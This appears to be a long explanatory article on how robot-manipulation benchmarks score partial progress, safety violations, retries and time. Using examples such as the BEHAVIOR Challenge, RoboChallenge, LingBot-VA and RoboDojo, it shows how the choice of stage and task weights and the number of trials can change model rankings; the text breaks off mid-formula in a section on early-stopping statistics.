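The winning policy's Q-score is no evidence that it followed written instructions. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025) started from π0.5 and replaced the text instruction with 50 learned codes, one per task. They note that the change technically removes the "L" (language) from "VLA". It made sense for the competition, because the same 50 tasks appeared in training and testing.

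### Conditions that were true from the start

Read literally, the BEHAVIOR formula gives credit for statements that were true before the robot moved. Rasouli and colleagues describe a lunchbox task with six statements, including one for each of three items in the box and one for a closed fridge. If the fridge had been closed from the start, a robot that did nothing would get one statement out of six, or about 17%.

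The 2025 leaderboard suggests that untouched doors rarely earned points. Three teams had Q-scores exactly equal to their success rates, between 0.8% and 1.4%, so they earned no partial credit in failed trials. Another four scored 0 on both measures. These results would be very unlikely if such points were common, unless these teams ran only a few of the tasks. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) announced a fix to its partial credit in October 2025, without saying what had been wrong. The published rules don't specify how to score conditions that were true from the start.

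Free points are a problem in at least one other evaluation. In *A Controlled Study*, the lowest partial-credit score on a tool-hanging task was one third, and 80% of trials scored exactly that. The paper records these scores but doesn't use them in its results, because they add little information beyond the success rate.

An evaluator could leave out every condition that was true at the start, but then a robot that opened the fridge and left it open would lose nothing. Subtracting the starting score avoids this:

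corrected score = (E − B) ÷ (1 − B)

Here B is the share of conditions true at the start and E is the share true at the end. If the fridge starts closed, the lunchbox trial goes from 1/6 to 4/6 and scores 60. If the robot leaves the fridge open, the score is 40. A robot that does nothing scores 0, and one that only makes things worse scores below 0.

### Success ends the trial

The code in BEHAVIOR's *predicate_goal* module ends the trial as soon as every statement is true, so a robot can undo partial progress but not a complete success. Under these rules, the robot with the three cups would score 33. If it had put the third cup in place, the trial would have ended with a score of 100, even if the robot's next movement would have swept all three onto the floor.

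Requiring the result to last reduces this difference. *Embodied Playground* (2026), a simulated benchmark of long tasks, requires a finished Tower of Hanoi puzzle to stay stable for one second. Some of its other tasks have waiting periods of half a second to three seconds. The benchmark also records broken rules throughout the trial, so a robot that makes an illegal move in the puzzle can't succeed by reaching the correct arrangement afterwards.

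### What the Q-score missed in the 2025 challenge

Rasouli and colleagues studied the two highest-ranked policies from the 2025 challenge. Eight robotics experts first watched 500 recordings of the winning policy and sorted its failures into ten categories. Failed grasps affected the most tasks. Collisions were also common, mostly with furniture and other objects the robot wasn't handling. In some trials the robot mixed up two tasks, putting chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge.

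Many other mistakes had no effect on the Q-score. A robot could drop an electric mixer on its way to the cabinet and still get full credit once the mixer was inside. Robots also dropped a chopping board on the floor, ran into a coffee machine and carried a bottle of water on its side without losing credit.

To count such mistakes, the researchers proposed a safety Q-score, called sQ. A goal statement earns its point only if it is true at the end and the robot placed and handled the object safely:

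sQ = (g₁p₁h₁ + … + gₙpₙhₙ) ÷ n

For each statement k, gₖ is 1 if the statement is true at the end, pₖ is 0 if an object such as a mug or kettle ends up tilted by more than 30 degrees, and hₖ is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled a critical object, such as an appliance or a plate. If the robot drops the mixer, puts all three appliances in the cabinet and leaves the cabinet open, Q is 75 and sQ is 50.

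Another version, seQ, adds a point for each supporting object, such as a table or chopping board, that the robot doesn't endanger or move by more than 10 cm. In the lunchbox example, the robot earns four of the six ordinary points but only one of the two for supporting objects, because it dropped the chopping board. Its seQ is 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%.

The researchers ran both policies again on 20 tasks of moderate difficulty. These are the averages out of 100, with the average number of violations per run of a task:

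| Policy | Q | sQ | seQ | Violations with target objects | Violations with other objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Learning Collective | 25.6 | 23.9 | 35.6 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Comet | 19.2 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

The drop from Q to sQ averages only about two points but is much larger on some tasks. Comet's score for the kitchen task fell from 20 to 5. The policies often failed before they could do much damage, and sQ can't remove points that a robot hasn't earned. The winning policy had violations with target objects on 17 of the 20 tasks, but its sQ was lower than its Q on only seven. When cooking bacon, Comet averaged 4.8 such violations per run, the most in the study, and both its Q and its sQ were 5.7.

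The seQ is higher than Q on average because it awards points for supporting objects unless the robot disturbs them. On the cabbage-cooking task, the winning policy scored 0 on Q and 38.9 on seQ. The published figures imply that this task has four ordinary points and five for supporting objects, so a robot that never moved would score about 56 on seQ. A safety score that can rank an idle robot above one that attempts the task is a poor basis for comparing policies, although the underlying record of violations is still useful.

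The study also found that the winning policy's scores varied considerably between runs. On three tasks, the new results differed from the official ones by more than 27 percentage points. Comparing Q with sQ is more reliable because both scores come from the same trials.

### Points lost for retries

A robot that succeeds on its fifth attempt is less useful than one that succeeds straight away, but much more useful than one that gives up. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, include retries in the score for Table30, a set of 30 tasks on real robots. Each trial is worth ten points, divided between stages, and the evaluator deducts half a point per retry. These are the stages for opening a drawer:

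| Stage | Points | Needed for success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm reaches the drawer | 2 | Yes |
| Gripper turns towards the handle | 3 | Yes |
| Drawer opens | 4 | Yes |
| Arm returns to its starting position | 1 | No |

Suppose the robot misses the handle twice, opens the drawer on the third attempt and then stops without moving its arm back. It earns nine points and loses one for the two retries, so it scores 8 out of 10, and the trial counts as a success.

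The evaluator ends the trial if a stage's score falls below zero or the robot fails more than four retries in a row. If a stage's score is its points minus its deductions, the trial ends at the third retry in a one-point stage and at the fifth failed retry in a four-point stage. On that reading, a stage's weight affects how many chances the robot gets as well as how much the stage counts.

Each task has ten trials, for a maximum of 100 points. Under most rubrics, every success earns full marks, so the progress score can't be lower than the success rate, but here it can. A version of π0.5 trained on many tasks put a cup on a coaster in seven of ten trials but scored only 63. Its successes alone could have earned 70, so it lost at least seven points, which would take 14 retries at half a point each if there were no other losses. The formula for the average score of failed trials therefore doesn't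 work on these results.

On the dishcloth-folding task, the score and the success rate rank the models differently. The version of π0.5 trained for that task succeeded in two trials and scored 24, while π0 never succeeded but scored 32. Yakefu and colleagues accept such differences because they think the two numbers measure different aspects of a trial.

Other evaluations limit retries without deducting points. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) allows at most three attempts per object in several tasks. A robot gets full credit for stacking a bowl on its third attempt, and none if all three attempts fail. By contrast, in a task where the robot draws letters with a computer mouse, Xiang and colleagues deduct five points out of 100 for each letter during which the robot drops the mouse and grasps it again.

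The World Robot Challenge 2020, a competition that included tidying a room, imposed much heavier penalties. According to the score sheets in *World Robot Challenge 2020 -- Partner Robot* (2022), a restart, a drop or a collision halved the points for an object. One robot got 20 points for delivering a softball and 10 for a small football that it had dropped on the way.

Scoring rules can also change what people let their robots do. *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) describes the winning entry in a contest where robots had to load and smooth as many T-shirts as possible in a limited time. When an attempt was clearly going wrong, the team stopped the robot and reset it, because waiting for an uncertain recovery would have lost them more points. This strategy suited the contest, but it left less evidence of how well the robot could recover.

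### Time as a limit, a bonus or a tie-breaker

Time limits affect scores even when a rubric gives no points for speed. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge stopped each trial after twice the average time people took, and the 2026 *Evaluation and Rules* reduces this limit to 1.5 times. The same slow but reliable policy could therefore get a lower Q-score in 2026.

The 2026 rules also limit computing time. The policy and the simulator together get one second for each simulator step allowed in the trial, not counting the policy's first response. A trial that exceeds this limit scores 0, whatever the robot has already achieved.

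Among policies that stay within the limits, speed and distance travelled only break ties in the Q-score. The only ties on the 2025 leaderboard were between the four teams at zero, so efficiency had no effect on who won. The World Robot Challenge gave speed much more weight. In part of the competition, it added 20 points for each minute left, the same number as for delivering the softball.

### Measuring how well the robot moved

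Some researchers measure movement quality separately from progress. Valle and colleagues had experts grade 908 successful trials, and also tested eight measures of a model's uncertainty and five of execution quality. One uncertainty measure is the average size of the change between consecutive actions, which is high when a robot hesitates or jerks. Fast, steady movement can also raise that number, so another measure is based on changes in velocity.

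Several of the 13 measures correlated moderately to strongly with the experts' grades. π0's successful trials were often of poor quality even though the model's confidence was generally high, so a model's confidence is not a safe substitute for watching the robot.

In *Trustworthy Evaluation of Robotic Manipulation*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) introduced a dataset of about 13,000 recorded trials and judged them on success, smoothness, safety and efficiency. Smoothness depends on how much the joints' speed and acceleration vary. Safety depends on collisions and other hazardous contact, and efficiency depends on the time taken compared with a human operator's time.

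Ten experts graded trials on a scale from 1 to 10. In the subset with published grades, successful trials received 3 to 10 and failures received 1 to 3. The experts rated nearly every success above nearly every failure, but they also graded the successes very differently from one another. Only 1.5% of the trials earned a 10.

Liu and colleagues also combine several measures into one score. A search algorithm chooses the weights and penalties that bring the order of the scores as close as possible to experts' rankings of the videos. If a trial involves a collision or a failure, the formula divides the relevant measures by a penalty factor. With a factor of 2, a smooth robot's measure of 80 would fall to 40 and a jerky robot's 40 would fall to 20, so the smooth robot would lose more points for the same collision.

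### One score or several

The case for penalties is that they make the score a better guide to whether people would want the robot. In Rasouli and colleagues' example, the mixer's owners would care that the robot dropped it, but a score of 75 does not reflect the drop. Leaving out the penalty is also a decision about weights, because it gives the drop a weight of zero.

The objection to a combined score is that it mixes whether a robot can do the task with how neatly it does it. In Table30, a policy that succeeds in all ten trials with four retries each scores 80, the same as a policy that gets full marks in eight trials and zero in the other two. The first policy probably needs a more accurate grasp, while the second may fail completely in certain object arrangements.

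The exact numbers in these penalties are also hard to justify. Half a point per retry, a 30-degree tilt and a 10 cm displacement are all reasonable, but so are other values. Fitting the weights to expert rankings, as Liu and colleagues do, makes them less arbitrary, but they still depend on what those experts cared about, and a factory might want quite different weights from a nursing home.

Making the avoidance of serious damage a condition for success is easier than deducting points for it, because nobody has to decide how many points the damage is worth. *WorldLeague* (2026) reports an average score for the goals a robot achieves and a separate success rate, which also requires the robot to respect every constraint. A robot that meets all its goals but breaks a constraint can score 100 for progress and still fail.

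For research, separate figures for success, progress, retries and violations seem more useful than one combined score because they show what needs fixing, but they don't always show which policy is best. On the toy-collecting task, the winning BEHAVIOR policy had a Q-score of 58.3 and averaged 1.1 violations with target objects per run, while Comet scored 55.0 with 0.1 violations. Each policy's sQ was the same as its Q-score, so sQ also ranked the winning policy first, but someone with fragile toys might well choose Comet.

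## How stages and weights change which model comes first

A progress score can put one model ahead of another that finishes the task more often. Whether this happens depends on how far each model usually gets and how much each stage is worth. Readers can check this if a paper reports how often each model reaches each stage.

### When every rubric gives the same order

With ordered stages, a model's average score is the weighted sum of its stage-reach rates. If aₖ and bₖ are the stage-reach rates of models A and B, then

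A's score − B's score = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

Because weights are never negative, A beats or ties B under any choice of weights if A's rate is at least as high at every stage. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If B's rate is higher at even one stage, B comes first under a rubric that puts nearly all its weight on that stage. When each model leads at some stage, which one comes first depends on the weights.

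This test gives a clear answer for 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the INT-ACT results above, because one model is ahead at all three stages (approaching the right object, grasping it and finishing the task). In the remaining pair, Magma approached the right object slightly more often than π0, but π0 led by 8 or 9 points at the other two stages. If those two stages have equal weights, Magma ranks above π0 only when approaching the object has more than 90% of the total weight.

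Published weights can be different enough to reverse an order. Suppose two policies attempt a task with three milestones:

| Milestone | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 90% | 80% |
| Second | 40% | 60% |
| Third (task finished) | 40% | 20% |

These are their average scores with the three sets of milestone weights described earlier:

| Weights | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
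| One third each (*AHA-WAM*) | 57 | 53 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 (zipper task) | 50 | 48 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 (dropper task) | 50 | 56 |

Policy B finishes half as often as policy A but comes first with the dropper weights.

The two sets of weights that favour A never give a later milestone less weight than an earlier one. For rubrics like that, an easier test to pass is to add each model's rates backwards from the last milestone and compare the totals at each step. A's totals are 40, 80 and 170, and B's are 20, 80 and 160. A is never behind, so it wins or ties under any rubric whose weights stay level or rise. This works because such a rubric is a mixture of simpler ones that each spread their weight equally over the last few milestones. The dropper weights fall from 0.6 to 0.2 at the end, so the test doesn't cover them.

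### The tipping weight for two stages

When a paper reports only grasping and finishing, one number shows how much the order depends on the rubric. Suppose A finishes more often than B but grasps the object less often. Let Δc be A's completion rate minus B's, and Δg be A's grasping rate minus B's, which is negative here. If grasping has weight w and finishing has the rest, A's lead is

wΔg + (1 − w)Δc

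The lead is zero at the tipping weight:

w* = Δc ÷ (Δc − Δg)

Model B overtakes model A when the weight on grasping, w, rises above w*. If grasping is worth half a point, w is 0.5, so A stays ahead only if its lead in finishing the task is larger than B's lead in grasping.

*SITCOM* (Saxena, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from an earlier generation, OpenVLA and Octo-small (the smaller version of Octo), on stacking a green block on a yellow one. The tests used SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots. Octo-small grasped the block more often, in 34.7% of trials compared with 12.5% for OpenVLA, but OpenVLA finished the task more often, in 4.2% of trials compared with 1.4%.

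OpenVLA's lead in finishing is 2.8 points and its deficit in grasping is 22.2 points, so the tipping weight is 2.8 ÷ 25.0, or about 11%. The average scores change with the weight of grasping as follows:

| Weight of grasping | OpenVLA | Octo-small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 20% | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 18.1 |

OpenVLA would therefore rank first by success rate, but Octo-small would rank first under nearly any rubric that gives points for grasping. Even the 20% weight that the zipper rubric gives its first milestone is enough to reverse the order.

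### A lead that may rest on one trial

OpenVLA's lead in finishing seems to depend on a single success. The standard SIMPLER setup has 24 trials for this task, and testers run Octo through them three times because its output is partly random. The published percentages match 3 grasps and 1 finished stack in 24 trials for OpenVLA, and 25 grasps and 1 finished stack in 72 trials for Octo-small. If OpenVLA's one success had been a failure, Octo-small would have led at both stages, and no choice of weights could have put OpenVLA first.

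Other published results for the same task don't show the same lead. *CronusVLA* (2025) reports 16.7% for grasping and 0% for finishing with OpenVLA, and *Green-VLA* (2026) lists 12.5% and 0%. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SIMPLER, did not test OpenVLA but reports 40.3% and 4.2% for Octo-small. That completion rate equals OpenVLA's best published result on this task, so Octo-small would come first if grasping earned any credit. *StarVLA* (2026) reports that SIMPLER results can vary noticeably between runs, and averages five complete runs for each setting.

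Newer models also do much better on the block task. The best version of *Green-VLA* grasped the block in 99.0% of trials and completed the task in 70.8%.

Li, Hsu and colleagues report a similar case for the task of putting a carrot on a plate. In simulation, Octo-Base grasped the carrot in 52.8% of trials and finished in 8.3%, while Octo-Small grasped it in 27.8% and finished in 9.7%. Octo-Small comes first only if grasping earns less than about 5% of full credit, and its lead in finishing is one trial in 72. On a real robot, Octo-Base led at both stages, with 50.0% against 20.8% for grasping and 25.0% against 8.3% for finishing. The simulated grasping rates predicted the real order better than the simulated completion rates did, perhaps because so few simulated trials succeeded.

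On block stacking, the three policies tested ranked in the same order for grasping as for finishing the task, both in simulation and on the real robot. Octo-Small led at both stages, so it would have come first however the stages were weighted.

### OpenVLA's table, split by scoring rule

Adding up OpenVLA's nine all-or-nothing tasks at the sink separately from the eight with half points gives these totals:

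| Group of tasks | Trials | RT-1-X | Octo | RT-2-X | OpenVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All or nothing | 90 | 15 | 13 | 30 | 60 |
| Half points possible | 80 | 16.5 | 21 | 56 | 60 |
| All tasks | 170 | 31.5 | 34 | 86 | 120 |

RT-1-X leads Octo by two points on the all-or-nothing tasks, but Octo leads over the whole table. OpenVLA has twice as many points as RT-2-X on the first group of tasks but only four more on the second.

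The two groups differ in their tasks as well as their scoring rules, so the scores are not enough to conclude that half points helped Octo and RT-2-X. All three tests of whether a policy can choose between two named objects are in the half-point group, and RT-2-X did well on them. In the all-or-nothing group, RT-1-X got six of its 15 points from one task, taking grapes out of a pot, on which Octo scored 0. Without that task, Octo would lead RT-1-X 13 to 9.

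Two objects appear in tasks scored under both rules. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate at its usual height, with no partial credit, OpenVLA beat RT-2-X by 8 to 1. When the plate was raised and half points were possible, both scored 4.5. For putting an eggplant in a pot, OpenVLA led 10 to 5 without clutter or half points, and 7.5 to 6 with both. The gaps may have shrunk because RT-2-X earned half points for unfinished attempts, but the raised plate and the clutter could also have shrunk them by making the tasks harder for OpenVLA.

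Extending the earlier limits on finished trials from the three language tasks to all 170 trials shows what could have happened if only finished tasks had counted:

| Model | Finished trials |
| --- | --- |
| RT-1-X | 15 to 30 |
| Octo | 14 to 32 |
| RT-2-X | 63 to 83 |
| OpenVLA | 102 to 117 |

OpenVLA ranks first with or without the half points, because even its lowest possible total is well above RT-2-X's highest. The ranges for RT-1-X and Octo overlap almost completely, so the published table can't show which of them finished more tasks.

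### Re-scoring two models step by step

With trial-by-trial records, researchers can apply a different rubric without running the robot again. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published such records for π0.5 and their own model, LingBot-VA, which predicts upcoming video frames and computes its movements from them. They ran 20 trials of each model on six real-robot tasks, alternating between the two models. A step earned one point if the robot completed it on the first attempt, half a point if it needed a retry, and nothing if it failed.

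Five of the tasks have a separate result for each step. The table below shows their scores under two other weightings. The first gives full credit for a step even after a retry. The second also gives full credit after a retry, but it gives half of the points to the last step and divides the rest equally among the earlier ones. Each cell shows LingBot-VA's score first and π0.5's second, in percent.

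| Task | Success rate | Published progress | Full credit after a retry | Half the points for the last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make breakfast | 75 / 70 | 97.0 / 73.0 | 97.5 / 73.0 | 96.4 / 73.9 |
| Pick screws | 70 / 50 | 82.5 / 74.0 | 90.0 / 84.0 | 91.9 / 84.4 |
| Unpack delivery | 65 / 25 | 84.5 / 73.0 | 86.0 / 79.0 | 78.1 / 58.8 |
| Fold pants | 70 / 30 | 76.7 / 30.0 | 76.7 / 30.0 | 75.0 / 30.0 |
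| Fold clothes | 35 / 30 | 48.8 / 62.9 | 54.2 / 69.2 | 46.5 / 53.5 |

Under both weightings, LingBot-VA leads on four tasks and π0.5 leads on folding clothes, as in the published progress scores. But the weighting can change the size of the lead a lot. In the task of unpacking a delivery, both models nearly always picked up the knife, pushed out the blade and passed the knife to the other hand, but LingBot-VA opened the lid far more often. Its lead is 7 points when all steps count equally and 19 when the last step gets half the points.

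On folding clothes, the success rate and the progress score put different models first. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that LingBot-VA leads on both measures in all six tasks, which their own table contradicts. These are the numbers of trials in which each model completed each step, including after a retry:

| Step | LingBot-VA | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold in half | 18 | 19 |
| Fold left sleeve | 11 | 16 |
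| Fold right sleeve | 10 | 16 |
| Fold again | 10 | 14 |
| Flatten | 9 | 12 |
| Put in place | 7 | 6 |

LingBot-VA is ahead only at the last step, by one trial. If the other five steps share the remaining points equally, it comes first only when the last step is worth more than 79% of the total, which makes the score close to a success rate.

The steps also show that the models need different improvements. LingBot-VA needed a retry for the first fold in seven trials and completed no later step in any of them. π0.5 usually got further, but it flattened the shirt in 12 trials and then failed to put it in place in six of them. Someone choosing a model to develop further might reasonably prefer π0.5 here, despite its slightly lower success rate.

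Even when the lead changes between steps, the difference can be too small to affect the ranking under realistic weights. On picking screws, π0.5 inserted the first of three screws in 19 trials and LingBot-VA in 17. With the other steps weighted equally, π0.5 would rank first only if that step were worth more than half of the points, and nobody is likely to write such a rubric. On unpacking a delivery, π0.5 was one trial ahead at two of the early steps, but LingBot-VA would lose its overall lead only if opening the lid were worth less than about 3% of the points.

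One objection to comparing models stage by stage is that, when a task has many stages, the lead will often change at some stage by luck. Requiring one model to lead at every stage would then leave many comparisons undecided. Calculating the tipping weight, the stage weight at which the overall winner changes, answers this objection by showing which of these lead changes could alter the winner under a sensible rubric.

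### Two standards for a finished breakfast

Success rates can also depend on scoring choices, as in the breakfast task. Under the published rule, a trial succeeds only if the robot completes all ten steps. π0.5 never completed all ten, yet the table lists 14 of its 20 trials as successes. In several of these trials, it failed to pour the water.

The 14 marked trials are exactly those in which π0.5 completed the last two steps, grasping the apple and serving the food. LingBot-VA also completed both of these steps in four trials that the table marks as failures, because it had missed the pouring or the placing of the bread. The evaluators therefore seem to have held LingBot-VA to a stricter standard than π0.5. Applying either standard to both models gives a much larger gap:

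| Standard for success | LingBot-VA | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 75% | 70% |
| Last two steps completed | 95% | 70% |
| All ten steps completed, retries allowed | 75% | 0% |

LingBot-VA comes first in every row, but its lead is 5, 25 or 75 points depending on the row. The published progress scores differ by 24 points and don't depend on where the evaluators set the threshold for success, so they are a better guide to this task than the published success rates.

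### How much a change of order matters

Two models can swap places in a ranking whether the difference in their real performance is small or large. Li, Hsu and colleagues devised a measure that accounts for the size of this difference when they compared rankings from simulated and real tests. For each model, they find the other models that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and take the largest gap in real success rate among those pairs. The average of these gaps over all the models is called the mean maximum rank violation. It is 0 when the simulation ranks every pair in the right order.

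In the carrot task, the simulation wrongly ranked Octo-Small ahead of Octo-Base. Their real success rates differed by 16.7 points, so each policy has a violation of 16.7 points. The third policy, RT-1-X, was ranked correctly and has a violation of 0. The average violation is 11.1 points.

The same calculation can compare two rubrics. For folding clothes, the model with the higher progress score has the lower success rate. The models differ by 5 points in success rate and by 14 points in progress. A reader who cares only about finished shirts therefore loses little by choosing the model with the higher progress score. Choosing by success rate is a bigger loss for a reader who wants a robot that gets most of the way, perhaps because a person can finish the job.

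RoboChallenge's dishcloth task and the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge produced the same kind of disagreement. In the dishcloth task, it depended on only two successes in ten trials, so chance could explain it.

### RoboDojo and the choice of tasks

An overall score weights tasks as well as stages, so the task weights can also change which model comes first. A model comes first under every possible mix of tasks only if no other model beats it on any task. General-purpose language models and specialised robot models have such different strengths that, when they are compared, one model is unlikely to match or beat all the others on every task.

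RoboDojo is a 2026 benchmark that reports both a success rate and an average score with partial credit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, divide its 42 simulated tasks into five groups and run each task 50 times. The overall result is the average of the five groups, so each group counts for 20% however many tasks it contains:

| Group | Tasks | Weight of each task |
| --- | --- | --- |
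| Generalisation to new scenes and objects | 12 | 1.7% |
| Memory | 6 | 3.3% |
| Precision | 8 | 2.5% |
| Long tasks | 8 | 2.5% |
| Open (tasks not in the training data) | 8 | 2.5% |

Because the task groups count equally, one memory task counts as much as two generalisation tasks. This weighting is meant to stop the largest group from dominating, but it can change which policy ranks first. Suppose one policy averages 70 on generalisation and 20 on memory, another averages 55 and 40, and both average 40 on everything else. The second leads by 43 to 42 when groups count equally, but the first leads by 45.7 to 44.3 when tasks count equally.

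GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, briefly led RoboDojo's simulation leaderboard, ahead of specialised robot models. According to the website Understanding Robots, it did very well on tasks that need knowledge or reasoning but only basic handling, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements. The strongest specialised models were more precise but couldn't cope with changes in what the task meant.

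Understanding Robots argues that adding even a couple of tasks that Astra was weak at might have put another model first. With RoboDojo's averaging, the effect would depend on which group those tasks were in. Adding two precision tasks to the precision group would leave that group's weight at 20%, and Astra's average for the group might hardly change. Putting the same two tasks in another group, or in a new sixth group, could lower Astra's overall score much more.

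A model's lead can be small enough that adding one task group reverses it. Suppose a benchmark weights five groups equally. A general-purpose model is ahead of a specialised one by an average of 10 points in four groups but is 30 points behind in the fifth, precision. The models would tie if precision had a weight of 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%. Its weight is 20%, so the general-purpose model leads by 2 points. If the benchmark added a second precision group with the same scores, precision would have a third of the weight and the specialised model would lead by about 3 points.

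RoboDojo has since separated the scores of systems like Astra from those of VLAs and world models (which predict how a scene will change). This avoids ranking very different systems by one average, but readers still have to compare the groups themselves to see which kind of system is better for a particular job.

### When first place survives partial credit

A large enough lead makes the details of partial credit irrelevant. AA-Robotics-Sim, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2026, is a benchmark of ten household and industrial tasks. Nine language models each write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. The mean scores are out of 100 and include credit for unfinished attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*:

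| Model | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than the one that led RoboDojo, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. If every completed attempt earned full marks, the other 39 averaged about 26 points each in partial credit, which added 10 points to the model's overall score.

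Astra would also have come first on completed attempts alone. A model with a mean score of 57.5 can't have completed more than 57 of 100 attempts, because 58 completions would give it a mean of at least 58, so no other model could have matched Astra's 61.

The order further down the ranking is much less certain. Gemini 4 Neon, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are within 0.7 points of each other, less than one completed attempt is worth. A small change in the points given for an unfinished task could easily change their order.

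The choice of tasks also affects the size of these scores. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse, which added 10 points to every mean without separating the models. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra aced the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. If that means full marks on every attempt, those three tasks and the warehouse account for 40 of its 61 completed attempts. On the other six tasks, it would have completed 21 of 60 attempts (35%), with a mean score of about 52. One of those six was loading laundry into a washing machine, and none of the nine models got any items inside.

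## How many trials a partial-credit comparison needs

With 10 or 20 trials per policy, luck can easily decide which policy has the higher success rate. Partial credit can make a comparison reliable with fewer trials, because it records differences between unfinished attempts. However, it compares policies by average points, which may not be what the evaluator wants to know.

### What 20 trials can show

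Suppose a policy finishes 14 of 20 trials, a success rate of 70%. Its true rate, the share it would finish over an unlimited number of similar trials, could be much lower or higher. If the true rate were 46%, the policy would have about a 2.5% chance of finishing 14 or more, and if it were 88%, about a 2.5% chance of finishing 14 or fewer. The range from 46% to 88% is a 95% confidence interval, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

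Extra trials narrow the range slowly. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the margin on either side is about 1 ÷ √N for N trials, if N is at least 36 and the success rate is between 25% and 75%. The margin is then about 14 percentage points for 50 trials, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400.

Comparing two policies is harder because both rates are uncertain. The same paper reports a test of Octo and OpenVLA on putting a carrot on a plate, with 100 trials each. OpenVLA succeeded in 76 trials and Octo in 68, and none of the statistical tests could establish which was better. If those were the true rates, a reliable comparison would need a budget of about 500 trials per policy.

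### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful robot evaluations so far. It compared policies trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations and then trained further on one task with policies trained on that task alone. The policies trained on varied demonstrations resemble VLAs but have a fairly small language component. The evaluation included 1,800 real trials and over 47,000 simulated ones, normally with 50 real or 200 simulated trials per policy on each task.

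For each real starting arrangement, the evaluator ran every policy once, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. The evaluator used a faint image of the intended scene, laid over the live camera picture, to put the objects back in the same places. An earlier paper from the institute, by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, also recommended that people who record demonstrations should not run the evaluation, because they know how to set up a scene so that the robot succeeds.

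The task designers wrote a list of equally weighted yes-or-no milestones for each long task. The real tasks have from seven milestones (clearing a kitchen counter) to 14 (coring and slicing an apple and putting the knife away). The simulated tasks have four to eight.

Separate reviewers rechecked about 27% of the real trials and disagreed with 2.31% of the original success labels and 6.25% of the rubric answers. At that rate, they would disagree with about one rubric answer per apple trial. A detailed rubric gives more information, but it also creates more chances for error.

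The team reported success and progress side by side. On the five long tasks in each setting, this is how many showed a statistically reliable advantage for the policy with the broader training:

| Setting | By success rate | By progress score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real robot | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulation, familiar conditions | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Simulation, changed lighting and appearance | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

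Barreiros and colleagues could measure many of their effects only because they ran more trials than is usual, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a later comparison of ways to train robot policies, uses a similar procedure, with blind trials run in random order and each scored for both success and progress.

### Why graded scores can need fewer trials

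The number of trials needed to detect a given gap between two average scores is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. For scores between 0 and 1 with an average of m, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m). It reaches that limit only if every trial scores 0 or 1, as in pass-or-fail scoring.

Pass-or-fail scores with an average of 0.5 have a variance of 0.25. Scores spread evenly over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have the same average but a variance of only 0.125, so detecting the same gap between two averages takes about half as many trials.

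But graded scores can also narrow the gap, as they did with the pancake policies described earlier. They help most when many attempts fail at different points.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Running ten more trials because the first 50 showed no clear winner, then repeating an ordinary statistical test, makes a false finding more likely. A test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of declaring one policy better when it isn't, and each repeat of the test adds another chance of that error. When Snyder and colleagues (2025) simulated an evaluator who ran an ordinary test after every trial, the rate of false findings rose above 5%.

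The STEP method lets an evaluator check pass-or-fail results repeatedly. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable rate of false findings and a maximum number of trials. Software then calculates, for each trial, which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It raises the allowed risk of a false finding gradually, so with a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 trials, each trial adds 0.1 percentage points.

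The number of trials depends on how different the policies are. When one towel-folding policy succeeded in 92% of trials and another in 56%, STEP reached a decision after 19 trials of each. On the simulated block-stacking task, Octo-Small succeeded in 3% of trials and Octo-Base in none. STEP needed 225 trials of each, though the limit on false findings was also stricter, at 1%.

### N-SCORE step by step

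N-SCORE, which Snyder and colleagues introduced in March 2026, extends early stopping to any score with a known minimum and maximum. The evaluator runs both policies once and records r₀, the baseline's score, and r₁, the new policy's score, each from 0 to 1. The pair of scores updates a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1:

Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ(1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

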